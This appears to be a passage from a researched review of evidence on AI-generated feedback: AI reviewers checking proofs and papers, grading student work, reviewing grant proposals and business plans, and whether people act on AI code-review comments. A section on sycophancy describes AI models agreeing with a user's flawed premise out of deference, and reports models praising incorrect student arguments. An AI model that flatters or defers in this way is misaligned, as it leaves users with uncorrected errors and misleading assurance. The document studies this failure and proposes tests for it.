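Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contained 29 equation and proof errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2 per cent), while the full tool, using the same model, found 26 (89.7 per cent). In a paper on Banach spaces, for example, the single call accepted a false claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

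The sample had only 29 errors, so the tool's underlying detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 96 per cent. The tool can also search the web, and Jayaram and colleagues don't describe any measures to stop it from finding the public withdrawal notes.

The Google team lists SPOT's original best result, 21.1 per cent, next to its own, but warns that the two results aren't directly comparable. SPOT's grader required a report to give the right location and describe the same error. The Google team's grader accepted any logically equivalent description, and one of the researchers checked each of its decisions. The original result also covers all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated figures, which o3 never detected. o3 found 62.6 per cent of the equation and proof errors when it had four attempts.

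Jayaram and colleagues don't report the tool's precision on SPOT, so its 26 detections could have come with a few false alarms or hundreds. In the original test, only 6.1 per cent of o3's reports matched a known error. Some of the others could have been real errors missing from the list, but the experts who examined four of the papers in detail found only one such case, a mistaken unit.

Barkallah and colleagues provide more evidence on false alarms. Besides the 100 corrected papers, they used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Mathematicians identified a total of 24 errors across 13 of the proofs.

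| Papers or proofs | Reviewer | Errors found | Reports matching no known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 SPOT papers, 29 errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 55.2% | Not reported |
| 26 SPOT papers, 29 errors | Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% | Not reported |
| 100 corrected papers, 109 errors | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 60% | Several per paper |
| 16 AI-written proofs, 24 errors | GPT-5.5, one run on the original proof | 54% | 24% of reports |
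| 16 AI-written proofs, 24 errors | GPT-5.5, one run block by block | 66% | 23% of reports |

The rows use different models and different errors, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But the last two rows are a fair comparison, and in them checking block by block found more errors without a higher share of unmatched reports.

How a system divides the work also matters. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* by Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), OpenAIReview, a system from a University of Chicago laboratory, not OpenAI, reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. It detected 68.4 per cent of planted faults in reasoning, compared with 36.8 per cent for a single prompt. Detection of small changes to formulas improved less, probably because a reviewer can often spot them without remembering the rest of the paper.

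Another system in the study, 'coarse', also reviews each section separately and has a special check for proofs. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found 20.7 per cent of all planted errors, compared with 31.0 per cent for a single prompt and 55.8 per cent for OpenAIReview. Its last stage filters the comments and may have removed some correct ones.

Even the better system raises doubtful points. Users of OpenAIReview's public website gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike, and their most common complaints were false positives and nitpicks. This fits the finding by Zubeldia and colleagues that mathematical objections were the least reliable kind.

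### What authors say the tool found

Google offered the Paper Assistant Tool to authors before the submission deadlines of two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Only the authors saw the reviews. The STOC version focused on mathematical rigour, and the ICML version also covered experiments. Both used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the SPOT results don't describe the tool these authors used.

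*Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) explains that the STOC reviews listed possible mistakes separately from typos and minor corrections. This puts the substantive points first if the tool classifies them correctly. One author reported "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages of technical material.

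For ICML, the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers, and 869 authors answered a survey. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 35.4 per cent of respondents whose papers contained theory said the tool had found significant gaps in the theory that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, the figure was 11.6 per cent. The Google team suggests that machine learning papers may be less mathematically rigorous.

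An hour of repairs is better evidence than a favourable rating, because the author had to accept that the problem was real. But repair time doesn't show how serious the fault was. One STOC author described an error as "easily fixable but still took me two hours to write down". Authors who found a bug may also have been more willing to answer the survey, so the 35.4 per cent may not hold for everyone who used the tool.

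Reported satisfaction is high but varies between accounts. The ICML retrospective reports that 73.3 per cent of 869 respondents, or about 637 people, found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The tool's own paper gives 90.7 per cent of 733 responses, or about 665 people. Leaving out some respondents can't explain the difference, because the smaller group includes more people who found the feedback helpful. The two accounts must have counted the answers differently.

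Authors can also find feedback helpful when much of it is wrong. More than 90 per cent of STOC respondents called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8 per cent said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. The latter figure was 64.8 per cent at ICML. An author may not mind dismissing nine mistaken objections if the tenth catches a serious error. The survey also can't show how many errors both the author and the tool missed.

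Jayaram and colleagues write that one of the most frequently reported problems was the tool wrongly claiming that a proof was incorrect. When NeurIPS offered authors a later version of the tool, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues warned them in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that it might flag correct statements as errors or miss flaws.

### The flaw in the SNARG paper

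One of the clearest cases of an AI reviewer finding a fatal flaw comes from cryptography. A SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) is a short certificate that lets someone check a claim about a long computation without repeating it. In a preprint, Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev announced a SNARG for NP, a very broad class of problems, with security that depended only on the difficulty of "learning with errors", a problem that researchers think even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Earlier constructions needed idealised models, assumptions that nobody can properly test, or extremely complex machinery.

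*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google model reviewed the preprint. The model wrote a review, checked its findings for mistakes and for claims it had made up, revised the review, checked it again and produced a final version. It was also instructed to mark every gap or unproven assumption.

The final review found that a construction did not meet the definition it was supposed to satisfy. The construction compresses a proof into a short digest, which the paper calls a "shadow". The definition requires two valid proofs that look the same in the inspected part to have identical shadows for every choice of random values. The construction guaranteed this only with high probability, so the shadows could differ for a few choices.

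As with the horses, the argument works in almost every case, but the exception ruins the conclusion. Instead of choosing random values fairly, an attacker could look for those for which the argument fails and use them to forge a certificate for a false claim. The definition and the construction each make sense separately, so a reviewer could find this structural fault only by comparing them.

Two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the main theorem. Guan and Yogev agreed and added a note in red to the preprint. Mohnblatt (2026) reports in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* that Guan and Yogev later withdrew the claim about SNARGs but kept other parts of the work.

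The model had also treated the mismatch as more than a technicality, so it judged the flaw's severity correctly. However, its review included less relevant objections too. Mohnblatt points out that it's unclear from the Google account whether any of these were false, or how the method would perform on a large sample of papers. The Google team also doesn't report an ordinary review of the same preprint, so we can't tell from this case how much the repeated checking helped.

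### Feedback on students' proofs

Someone commenting on a student's proof has to find where the reasoning first goes wrong, decide whether the strategy could work, and say whether the writing is clear. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for marking competition proofs, has separate fields for the overall structure, the location of each error, and clarity and notation. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends separating conceptual errors from notation errors and missing justification. In an example from *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), an AI tutor ignored the misspelling "gievn" and commented on the student's logic, as its prompt had instructed.

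*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a model's judgements match those of teaching assistants. Graduate and undergraduate assistants and OpenAI's o3-mini marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question, scoring the solution and the writing separately. Graduate assistants agreed with undergraduate assistants on 86.7 per cent of the marks for solutions, but with the model on 67.3 per cent. For writing, the figures were 95.3 and 82.0 per cent.

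When two graduate assistants gave different marks, one of them had often missed an error. The model disagreed with the assistants for other reasons. It often identified a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different strategy from the instructor's. On the last part of the question, it agreed with the assistants only a third of the time.

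Thirteen other assistants then ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. When both human assistants had commented, the model's feedback came first in 28 of 81 rankings, slightly more than the graduate assistants' 25. The rankers liked the model's detailed explanations of major errors but found its feedback wordy when a solution was largely correct.

Human marks are not a very reliable standard either. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 65 solutions to first-year problems on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave the same mark to only 32.3 per cent of them. An earlier study cited there found that professors' marks varied mainly because the professors disagreed about how serious a mistake was.

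Gohr and colleagues built a tutoring system for Imperial College London and tested three models in it on deliberately difficult cases. In one case, a student had to prove that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The student mislabelled a set and relied on Dirichlet's theorem, an advanced result not allowed in this elementary course. With o4-mini, the system rightly called the use of the theorem a major gap and the wrong label a minor one.

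It did much worse on a question about how much of a secret key an eavesdropper could learn from a hash, or scrambled fingerprint, of the key's first 1,000 binary digits. The student wrongly argued that since nobody can reverse the hash, the eavesdropper could learn nothing. In fact, the eavesdropper can calculate a short list of candidates for roughly the first half of the key and use the hash to pick out the right one.

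All three models accepted the student's basic argument and suggested ways to improve it. GPT-5 corrected a small technical point about factoring but praised the student's incorrect conclusion. When given a largely correct solution instead, all three rejected it. In this version of the system, a model first writes a marking scheme for the question, and the schemes contained the same misunderstanding as the student's answer. Comparing the answer with the scheme therefore couldn't reveal the flaw.

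These are single examples that the researchers designed to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how common such failures are. With GPT-5, a different version that analysed the student's answer carefully before writing feedback did very well on four of the five difficult cases. On the question about the secret key, it objected to the wrong answer but didn't point towards the right one.

### What a formal proof checker can settle

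Programs such as Lean can determine whether the steps of a proof are valid. Someone first translates the theorem and proof into a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules and earlier results. It would reject the proof about horses because line 5 assumes that some horse belongs to both groups, which is false when there are only two horses.

A formal checker can't verify that the formal theorem is the one the author meant. Suppose someone translates the claim as "for every *n*, there is some group of *n* horses that are all the same colour". Replacing "any group" with "some group" makes the claim much weaker, and a valid proof of it wouldn't establish anything about horses in general. Gohr and colleagues note that translating a question into formal mathematics can be a large part of the work, especially when the question describes a situation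 in words.

It also doesn't comment on clarity or elegance. A needlessly complicated proof will pass if it is valid, and a student with a good idea and one gap gets no credit for the idea. Barkallah and colleagues say that formalising research mathematics can take months or years of expert work, even with AI. Formalising isn't always so hard. Mohnblatt reports that a colleague used AI to formalise one of Mohnblatt's recent papers in Lean.

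Reviewers who read ordinary language can check whether a proof addresses the right theorem. For the AI-written research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare the statement in the proof with the original problem before checking the argument. When Gohr and colleagues ran their tutoring system on a course's model solutions, it found two that proved the wrong statement.

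## Does AI feedback on plans question the plan itself?

AI models readily criticise the parts of a plan, but there is little direct evidence on whether they question the assumption the whole plan depends on. When researchers weakened real grant proposals, a small AI model missed nearly four in five of the weaknesses they introduced. In a field experiment in Kenya, access to an AI adviser made no clear difference to small businesses on average, and the weaker ones did worse with it.

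A reviewer can check most proofs without leaving the page, but whether a plan works depends on facts that its text may not mention. Here is an invented business plan:

> **Coffee kiosk, Mill Street.** About 400 commuters walk past the kiosk to the station every weekday morning. If one in ten spends £4, the kiosk takes £160 a day, or £3,520 in a month with 22 working days. Rent is £1,200 and supplies cost £900, which leaves £1,420 for the owner. The kiosk opens on 1 March, after two weeks of leafleting.

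Each part is sensible and the sums are right. But in April the rail company will open a new entrance on the far side of the station, and only about 100 commuters a day will still walk down Mill Street. The kiosk will then take £880 a month, which doesn't cover the rent.

One reviewer writes, "Leaflets may not be enough. Add a loyalty card and a launch-day discount." Another writes, "Everything here depends on 400 people walking past. When did you count them, and is anything about to change their route?" The first comment would change what the owner does and might bring in a few more customers, so it isn't a surface comment, but the plan would still fail in April. The second reviewer only has to notice which figure all the others depend on and ask the owner to check it. They don't need to know about the new entrance.

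A missing step or a wrong goal can be just as hard to see. The owner may need a street trading licence and not have applied for one. Or they may hope to give up a job that pays £2,500 a month, in which case the kiosk will disappoint them even if every forecast is correct. A reviewer can learn of that goal only by asking what the kiosk is for, just as a writing tutor asks to see the assignment.

### Weakened grant proposals

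Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, used 42 kinds of change to plant weaknesses in six real applications to the EPSRC, which funds engineering and physical science research in the UK. Some changes removed a key team member or the justification for a cost, while others made the schedule unrealistically short or replaced the project's partners with irrelevant ones. They made a proposal fit the funding call poorly by rewriting the call.

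The reviewer was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that the team could run on its own machines, since grant proposals are confidential. It reviewed each proposal in three ways: in one go, in four groups of sections, and as a "council" of five personas, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, whose reviews a "chair" then combined. Three other AI models judged whether each review had criticised the planted weakness. These detection rates, calculated from the published counts, give half credit for a partial match:

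| What the researchers weakened | In one go | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| The team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Overall, the model found 21.2 per cent of the weaknesses. It did best when the fault was a mismatch between two documents it had been given. The easiest change to detect was a new requirement in the call that the proposal did not address, which the model caught about 70 per cent of the time. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model had also learned from its training what such calls normally look like. The kiosk's owner has no second document that would contradict the plan.

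The model was worst at noticing problems of clarity, so it was paying little attention to presentation. For example, it never objected when the researchers removed the explanations of acronyms. Thorne and colleagues think it worked out the meanings from context instead of pointing out that the explanations were missing. Filling such gaps helps a reader, but it is risky when reviewing a plan, because the reviewer may just as easily supply a missing reason instead of pointing out that the plan lacks one.

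Human reviewers did notice missing reasons. Before planting the weaknesses, the team asked four experienced EPSRC reviewers to comment on sections of the original proposals. The reviewers complained that they often had to guess whether the work was feasible, for instance because the applicants described no preliminary experiments.

For two of the proposals, the researchers compared the model's review with four expert reviews. On ethics, the model raised specific concerns about data governance, privacy law and environmental sustainability, while the experts mostly said in general terms that the arrangements were adequate. Human raters found the model's comments largely valid, but Thorne and colleagues conclude that the comments focused more on compliance than on the broader question of whether the project deserved public money.

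Checking whether proposals follow the rules is still useful. *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* describes an early check at the University of California, San Francisco, in which an AI model agreed with people on 23 of 27 proposals. But a proposal that follows every rule can rest on a false assumption.

The raters also couldn't say whether the model had found a proposal's main weakness. To protect the applicants' ideas, the raters worked section by section and none saw a whole proposal, so they couldn't assess how well its sections fitted together. The detection rates come from one small model and six computer science proposals from a single institution. Larger models might do much better, given how widely the models' results varied in the tests on research papers.

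### A proposal without a question

*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) collected research proposals from a computer science course at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Instructors had scored each proposal on 36 criteria, and the researchers asked seven AI models to score 55 of the drafts. The experiment tests marking rather than written feedback, but the marks show whether a model recognises a serious fault when its instructions tell it where to look.

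One student's draft proposed improving AI tools for cancer treatment by including data on the tissue around a tumour. An instructor commented that the goals were broad and "the main research question is not clearly stated". On the criterion for a clear research question, scored out of 2, one instructor gave the draft 1 and another gave it 0, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 1 and GPT-5.2 gave it 0. Other models gave it full marks, including Llama 3.3, which described the question as clearly formulated.

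Some of the models seem to have inferred a question from the student's goals and then given the student credit for it. Full marks would have given the student no reason to revise. The student had the instructors' feedback instead, and the revised proposal scored 2.

This is a single example, and the fault was visible in the text. The course's criteria are meant to work for any topic, so they cover whether a proposal states a question and a method. They can't show whether the hospital data exists or whether somebody has already answered the question. A proposal also has no results that might help a reviewer judge its significance, and how AI reviews judge significance was already a common complaint with finished papers.

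Expert judgement is also an unreliable standard here. When two instructors scored the same draft, their agreement averaged 0.36 on the schedule, 0.18 on the methodology and 0.11 on the motivation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zyska and colleagues warn that this measure can be misleadingly low when most drafts get the same score, but their measure of raw agreement was also higher for the schedule than for the other two. If experts disagree about whether a project has a good rationale, researchers will struggle to compile an agreed list of plans' main weaknesses for testing AI models.

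The Linux kernel benchmark is the closest evidence for software, but its AI reviewers examined finished code and had instructions to look for design trade-offs. Someone who asks for comments on a design document before anyone has written the code gives the AI no code to examine and no instruction to look for trade-offs.

### Business advice in Kenya

The best evidence on what happens when people act on AI advice comes from *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a randomised experiment with 640 small business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food outlets and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year.

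Half of the owners received free, unlimited access through WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, with instructions tailored to small businesses in Kenya. The other half received standard business training guides, which earlier research suggests people seldom read. Giving both groups something reduced the risk that the AI group would report better results only because they thought the researchers expected it. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the following two months and combined their reported revenue and profit into one index.

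On average, the adviser had no statistically significant effect. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The researchers had planned in advance to look separately at owners whose businesses had been performing below and above the median:

| Businesses before the experiment | Effect of access to the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval | Rough change in revenue or profit |
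|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 standard deviations | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
| Above the median | +0.19 standard deviations | −0.02 to +0.38 | About 15% higher |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones, because the interval around the estimated benefit includes zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

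In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker businesses did worse because their owners asked for help with harder tasks. The published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the gap to which pieces of advice the owners chose to implement. It finds no sign that differences in the owners' questions or in the answers caused the gap.

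*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an AI adviser that gave business owners both generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas suited to their particular business. Owners of weaker businesses were more likely to act on the generic ones, which often raised costs or reduced margins without attracting enough new customers. Among the stronger businesses, an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

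The researchers conclude that owners of stronger businesses had better judgement about which advice to follow. That is plausible, but the experiment randomised access to the adviser, not the choice of advice. These owners may also have had more money to try something new, whereas cutting a price requires no investment.

This study tested business advice given in response to whatever the owners asked. It didn't measure whether the adviser could find the main fault in a written plan. But it shows why leaving a false assumption unchallenged can do harm. "Lower your prices" is good advice only if high prices are keeping customers away. At the kiosk, a discount in April would bring in less money from each remaining customer without bringing back the 300 commuters who now use the other entrance.

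The adviser's format may have contributed to the problem. The researchers had told it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions, explaining the benefits of each and how to carry it out. That format suits an owner who has asked the right question, but one who asks how to advertise when the real trouble is the location needs an adviser that challenges the question.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access". The owners whose plans most need challenging may therefore be the least able to tell when the AI hasn't challenged them. In the management article, the researchers suggest giving the AI more information about the user's business, including its finances and competitors. This might have made the advice less generic, but the kiosk's owner could supply full accounts and still not think to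 mention the station. The experiment took place in 2023, so it can't show how owners would fare with current models.

### Agreeing with the author's premise

An AI model may also not question an assumption because it tends to agree with its user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Someone who writes "Help me improve my kiosk plan" implies that the kiosk is a good idea. If the model replies by suggesting a loyalty card, the reply doesn't show whether the model was deferring to the owner, hadn't noticed that the plan depends on the commuters, or was just doing what the owner asked.

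More negative feedback isn't necessarily better. In Thorne and colleagues' comparison with the expert reviews, 41.7 per cent of the model's points were negative when it reviewed a proposal in one go, compared with 17.4 per cent of the experts' points. Yet the same method found only about one in six of the planted weaknesses. The model had the funder's guidelines for reviewers and wasn't writing to please an applicant, so sycophancy is an unlikely explanation for what it missed.

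AI systems can also agree with a false premise for reasons other than deference. Gohr and colleagues' tutoring system accepted a student's mistaken argument about a secret key, and the system's own marking schemes contained the same mistake.

Researchers could test whether a model misses a flaw or withholds criticism out of deference by giving it the same flawed plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's. If its feedback challenges the figure of 400 commuters only in the competitor's plan, the model can detect the assumption but omits the criticism when the user might be disappointed. If its feedback challenges the figure in neither version, prompting the model to be more critical may produce only more complaints about the leaflets. Neither Thorne's team nor Zyska's made this comparison, and the Kenyan experiment didn't vary who had proposed an idea.

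Asking people whether they liked the feedback can't replace such a test. In *Student perceptions of GenAI as a virtual tutor*, 85 per cent of participants in a research training course for health professionals agreed that AI feedback on their research plans was valuable, and 78 per cent said it had helped them improve the plan. Their written comments rarely disagreed with the feedback. Before April, the kiosk's owner might well rate the loyalty card just as highly.

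## Which AI comments do people act on, and does the work improve?

People don't act on most AI comments, but they don't clearly prefer the trivial ones. The main exception is software, where programmers act less often on comments about design than on those about readability or bugs. Revised work tends to be somewhat better. The best evidence of improvement comes from a university course in which teaching assistants checked the AI's suggestions before students saw them, so it doesn't show what effect the comments would have had without that check.

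### Small fixes and large ones

If people mostly act on comments that are quick to address, we would expect them to act on a larger share of surface comments than of substantive ones. Three teams have compared how people respond to different kinds of comment.

Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, sampled 4,000 comments that an AI reviewer left on code at the software company Atlassian. They counted a comment as resolved if a programmer later changed the exact line it referred to.

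In *Democratizing Writing Support with AI*, Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci (2026) studied a year of use of PEER, a free website where school students in Germany can submit a text, get AI feedback and submit a new version. They checked whether a student's next draft scored higher on whatever the feedback had recommended working on, such as the conclusion.

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had an AI system give referees at ICLR 2025 feedback on their reviews of papers. It prompted referees to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. The researchers then used an AI model to estimate which suggestions the referees had worked into their reviews.

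| Setting | Subject of the AI comment | Followed by a change or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Code at Atlassian | Readability | 43.3% |
| Code at Atlassian | Bugs | 41.9% |
| Code at Atlassian | Maintainability | 36.2% |
| Code at Atlassian | Design | 28.6% |
| School texts | Conclusion | 25.3% |
| School texts | Spelling and punctuation | 23.3% |
| School texts | Linguistic style | 10.7% |
| Reviews at ICLR | Extra analyses, comparisons or references | 18% |
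| Reviews at ICLR | Theory and proofs | 18% |
| Reviews at ICLR | Figures and format | 14% |

The percentages mean something different in each setting, so they can only be used to compare comments within the same setting. Students improved their conclusions about as often as their spelling. Referees were least likely to adopt suggestions about figures and format, though the differences at ICLR were not statistically significant. The ICLR system removed suggestions that looked superficial or nitpicky before referees saw them, so the experiment can't show whether referees would have acted on them.

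At Atlassian, the difference between how often programmers act on readability comments and on bug comments could be due to chance. They act on design comments less often, which suggests that they favour local fixes over structural ones rather than minor fixes over serious ones. A very serious bug can be on a single line and take only a minute to correct.

Goldman and colleagues suggest that programmers hesitate over design comments because these call for broader changes and more discussion. The way the study counted resolved comments may also have made some design comments look ignored when they weren't. In the online shop example, suppose an AI reviewer comments on the line with the new student discount that invoices don't include it. The programmer fixes the invoice function in another file, but the line with the comment stays the same, so the comment counts as unresolved. A comment about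 a badly named variable doesn't have this problem, because renaming the variable almost always changes the line.

The design figure also comes from a fairly small group of comments, at most 361 of the 4,000, because the other three categories account for 3,639. GPT-4.1 sorted the comments, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators in the researchers' test on a sample.

A changed line doesn't prove that the programmer fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that accepts −3 as a quantity when it should accept only positive numbers. If the programmer merely reformats the line, the comment looks resolved. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The version after that is correct, but then a change to a different function brings the fault back.

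Alenezi created revision histories like this for small Python programs and applied a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed. The rule wrongly classed as fixed 72.9 per cent of the versions that still contained the fault. The error rate could be much lower in real projects, because Alenezi designed these histories to include partial repairs and relapses. But the Atlassian figures are better evidence of which comments programmers responded to than of which faults they removed.

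### What makes a programmer respond

A more demanding test is whether later code changes address the comment. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI review tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Four of the tools left enough usable comments for a detailed comparison. The researchers used AI models to judge whether programmers had addressed 4,486 comments from these four tools and 1,166 from people working on the same projects.

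Programmers addressed 60 per cent of the comments from humans and between 0.9 and 19.2 per cent of those from AI tools, depending on the tool. Zhong's team found a similar gap for replacement code, with programmers adopting 56.5 per cent of the suggestions from humans and 16.6 per cent of those from AI.

Part of the difference is that many AI comments contained no specific suggestion. About 40 per cent of the comments from the most widely used tool made no suggestion or only a very general one. One common comment was that it was hard to suggest anything "without more context".

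Among AI comments that did make a specific suggestion, several features went with a higher chance of a change:

- **Replacement code:** programmers addressed 23.2 per cent of comments that were more than about half code, compared with 4.2 per cent of those with no code.
- **A precise location:** the two tools that commented on particular lines did better than the two that commented on a whole file at once.
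- **An invitation:** for both tools that programmers could choose to start by hand, comments from those reviews led to changes more often than comments from automatic ones.
- **A newer contributor:** programmers with up to 124 earlier contributions to the project addressed 16.1 per cent of comments, compared with 3.3 per cent among the most experienced.

Programmers also addressed shorter comments more often in an analysis that combined human and AI comments. If a comment supplies the code, the programmer can copy it instead of working out a solution. This could favour local fixes, since a corrected condition fits into a comment more easily than a new way of calculating prices across a shop. Programmers were also more likely to address human comments that were mostly code (89.9 per cent) than those with none (71.2 per cent).

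The subject of the comment also mattered. In the combined analysis, comments about concurrency were more likely to lead to changes. Concurrency faults arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, as when two payments update one account. Variable naming was not among the ten most influential features. These results would be surprising if programmers only wanted easy fixes.

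These are associations, so adding code to a comment won't necessarily make programmers act on it. The most successful tool, CodeRabbit's, commented on specific lines, but its prompt also ran to more than 400 words and included an instruction to avoid generalities. The models, from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, are now old. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's comments were followed by changes more often than GPT-3.5's, but several features of the tool and the comment predicted changes better than the choice of model did.

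### An AI draft with a human editor

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested whether acting on comments makes the work better. Their study took place in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each of two essays, the students handed in a draft, received comments and revised it.

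One group of assistants used FeedbackWriter, a system built on GPT-4o. For each of the instructor's marking criteria, it highlighted the relevant sentences, assessed whether the student had met the criterion, and drafted a comment. The assistants could use the comment, edit it or ignore it, and students saw only what an assistant chose to include. The other group had the same criteria, a similar screen and the same bank of comments from earlier years, but no AI suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants and their classes to the groups, then swapped the groups for the second essay.

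The criteria covered economics rather than writing quality, so a higher score meant that the revised essay contained more of the analysis the instructor wanted. For instance, when a student had discussed only how a tax affects consumers, FeedbackWriter's suggested comment began, "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?"

Average scores rose from 47 to 69 per cent with FeedbackWriter and from 50 to 67 per cent without it. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, the researchers estimated FeedbackWriter's advantage at 5 percentage points, or about two more criteria met. They report an effect size of 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. That seems high, because 5 points is only about 0.3 of the final scores' standard deviation of 17 points. The researchers may have used a standard deviation that excludes variation they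 had already adjusted for, such as differences between first drafts.

GPT-4o also scored the essays, with the same method it had used to judge the drafts, so the scores are not independent of the feedback. If it wrongly marked a criterion as missing from a draft, and the assistant passed that comment on, the student could gain a mark by revising to fit the error. The scores are still reasonable, since an expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6 per cent of GPT-4o's judgements.

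The effect of better comments is also hard to separate from the effect of more comments. On first drafts of the first essay, assistants gave 10.5 comments each with FeedbackWriter and 6.6 without it. For the second essay, the figures were 15.1 and 7.5. Assistants didn't spend more time overall with FeedbackWriter, so the extra comments may be a real benefit of the system, but they don't show that an AI comment is better than a human one.

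A substantial part of the feedback students received came from the assistants' editing. About half of the comments started as AI suggestions, and the assistants overruled 11.3 per cent of GPT-4o's judgements. When a student had misunderstood a central concept, some assistants replaced several of the AI's comments with one about the concept. FeedbackWriter checked each criterion separately, so it could list five symptoms of a misunderstanding without identifying the misunderstanding, and the assistants decided what to prioritise.

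Students took a test on the same material after handing in their revised essays. The FeedbackWriter group averaged 59 per cent and the other group 56 per cent, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The feedback improved the essays, but there's no good evidence that it taught the students more economics.

### AI feedback without an editor

Replacing the teacher produced a different result. In *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025) had 90 students at the University of Zurich analyse a fictitious school evaluation and propose improvements. The students were randomly assigned to receive comments from a teacher, a fellow student or a version of GPT-4 that had the course materials. All three used the same criteria and template, and the students didn't know where their comments came from.

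The table shows the average quality of the revised work, adjusted for the quality of the first version.

| Quality of the revised work | Teacher feedback | Peer feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentation (out of 4) | 3.04 | No significant difference from either | 2.59 |
| Formal quality (out of 6) | 4.64 | 4.65 | 4.17 |
| Content (out of 18) | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

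Teacher feedback led to much better argumentation than AI feedback, by 0.82 standard deviations. The argumentation score included academic writing style, so not all of the difference is about reasoning. AI feedback also did worst on formal quality, which covered citations, typos and length. Teachers' comments led to better results on both substance and surface, so the study doesn't fit the idea that AI feedback polishes the surface while teachers deal with the substance.

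The experiment had about 30 students in each group, so it could reliably detect only fairly large differences. AI feedback may still have been somewhat better or worse for content. The teachers had around half an hour for each assignment, which is more than many teachers can spare.

Yet the students rated the AI's comments as fairer, giving them 8.5 out of 10 compared with 6.7 for the teachers' comments, and found the two about equally useful. If the university had chosen a source of feedback by students' fairness ratings, it would have chosen the one that led to weaker arguments.

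Most students who used PEER unsupervised never sent back a revised text. Among the 18,741 texts in the year's 23,650 submissions, Bühler and colleagues identified 2,800 that students had revised and resubmitted. OpenAI's o1 model scored these on a five-point scale, and the average rose by 0.067 points between the first and last versions. The overall score rose for about 19 per cent of the texts, fell for 13 per cent, and stayed the same for 67 per cent.

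Scores for conclusions rose the most, by 0.138 points, compared with 0.068 for spelling and punctuation and 0.056 for the logic of the plot or argument. Students who revised corrected more than their spelling, but no part of their writing improved much. The amount of text they changed was unrelated to how much their scores rose.

PEER had no control group, so some students may have improved because a teacher helped them or because they read the text again the next day. Texts with the lowest first scores gained the most, which could partly be chance. If the model happens to mark a text too harshly the first time, the text's next score will probably be higher even if the student changes very little.

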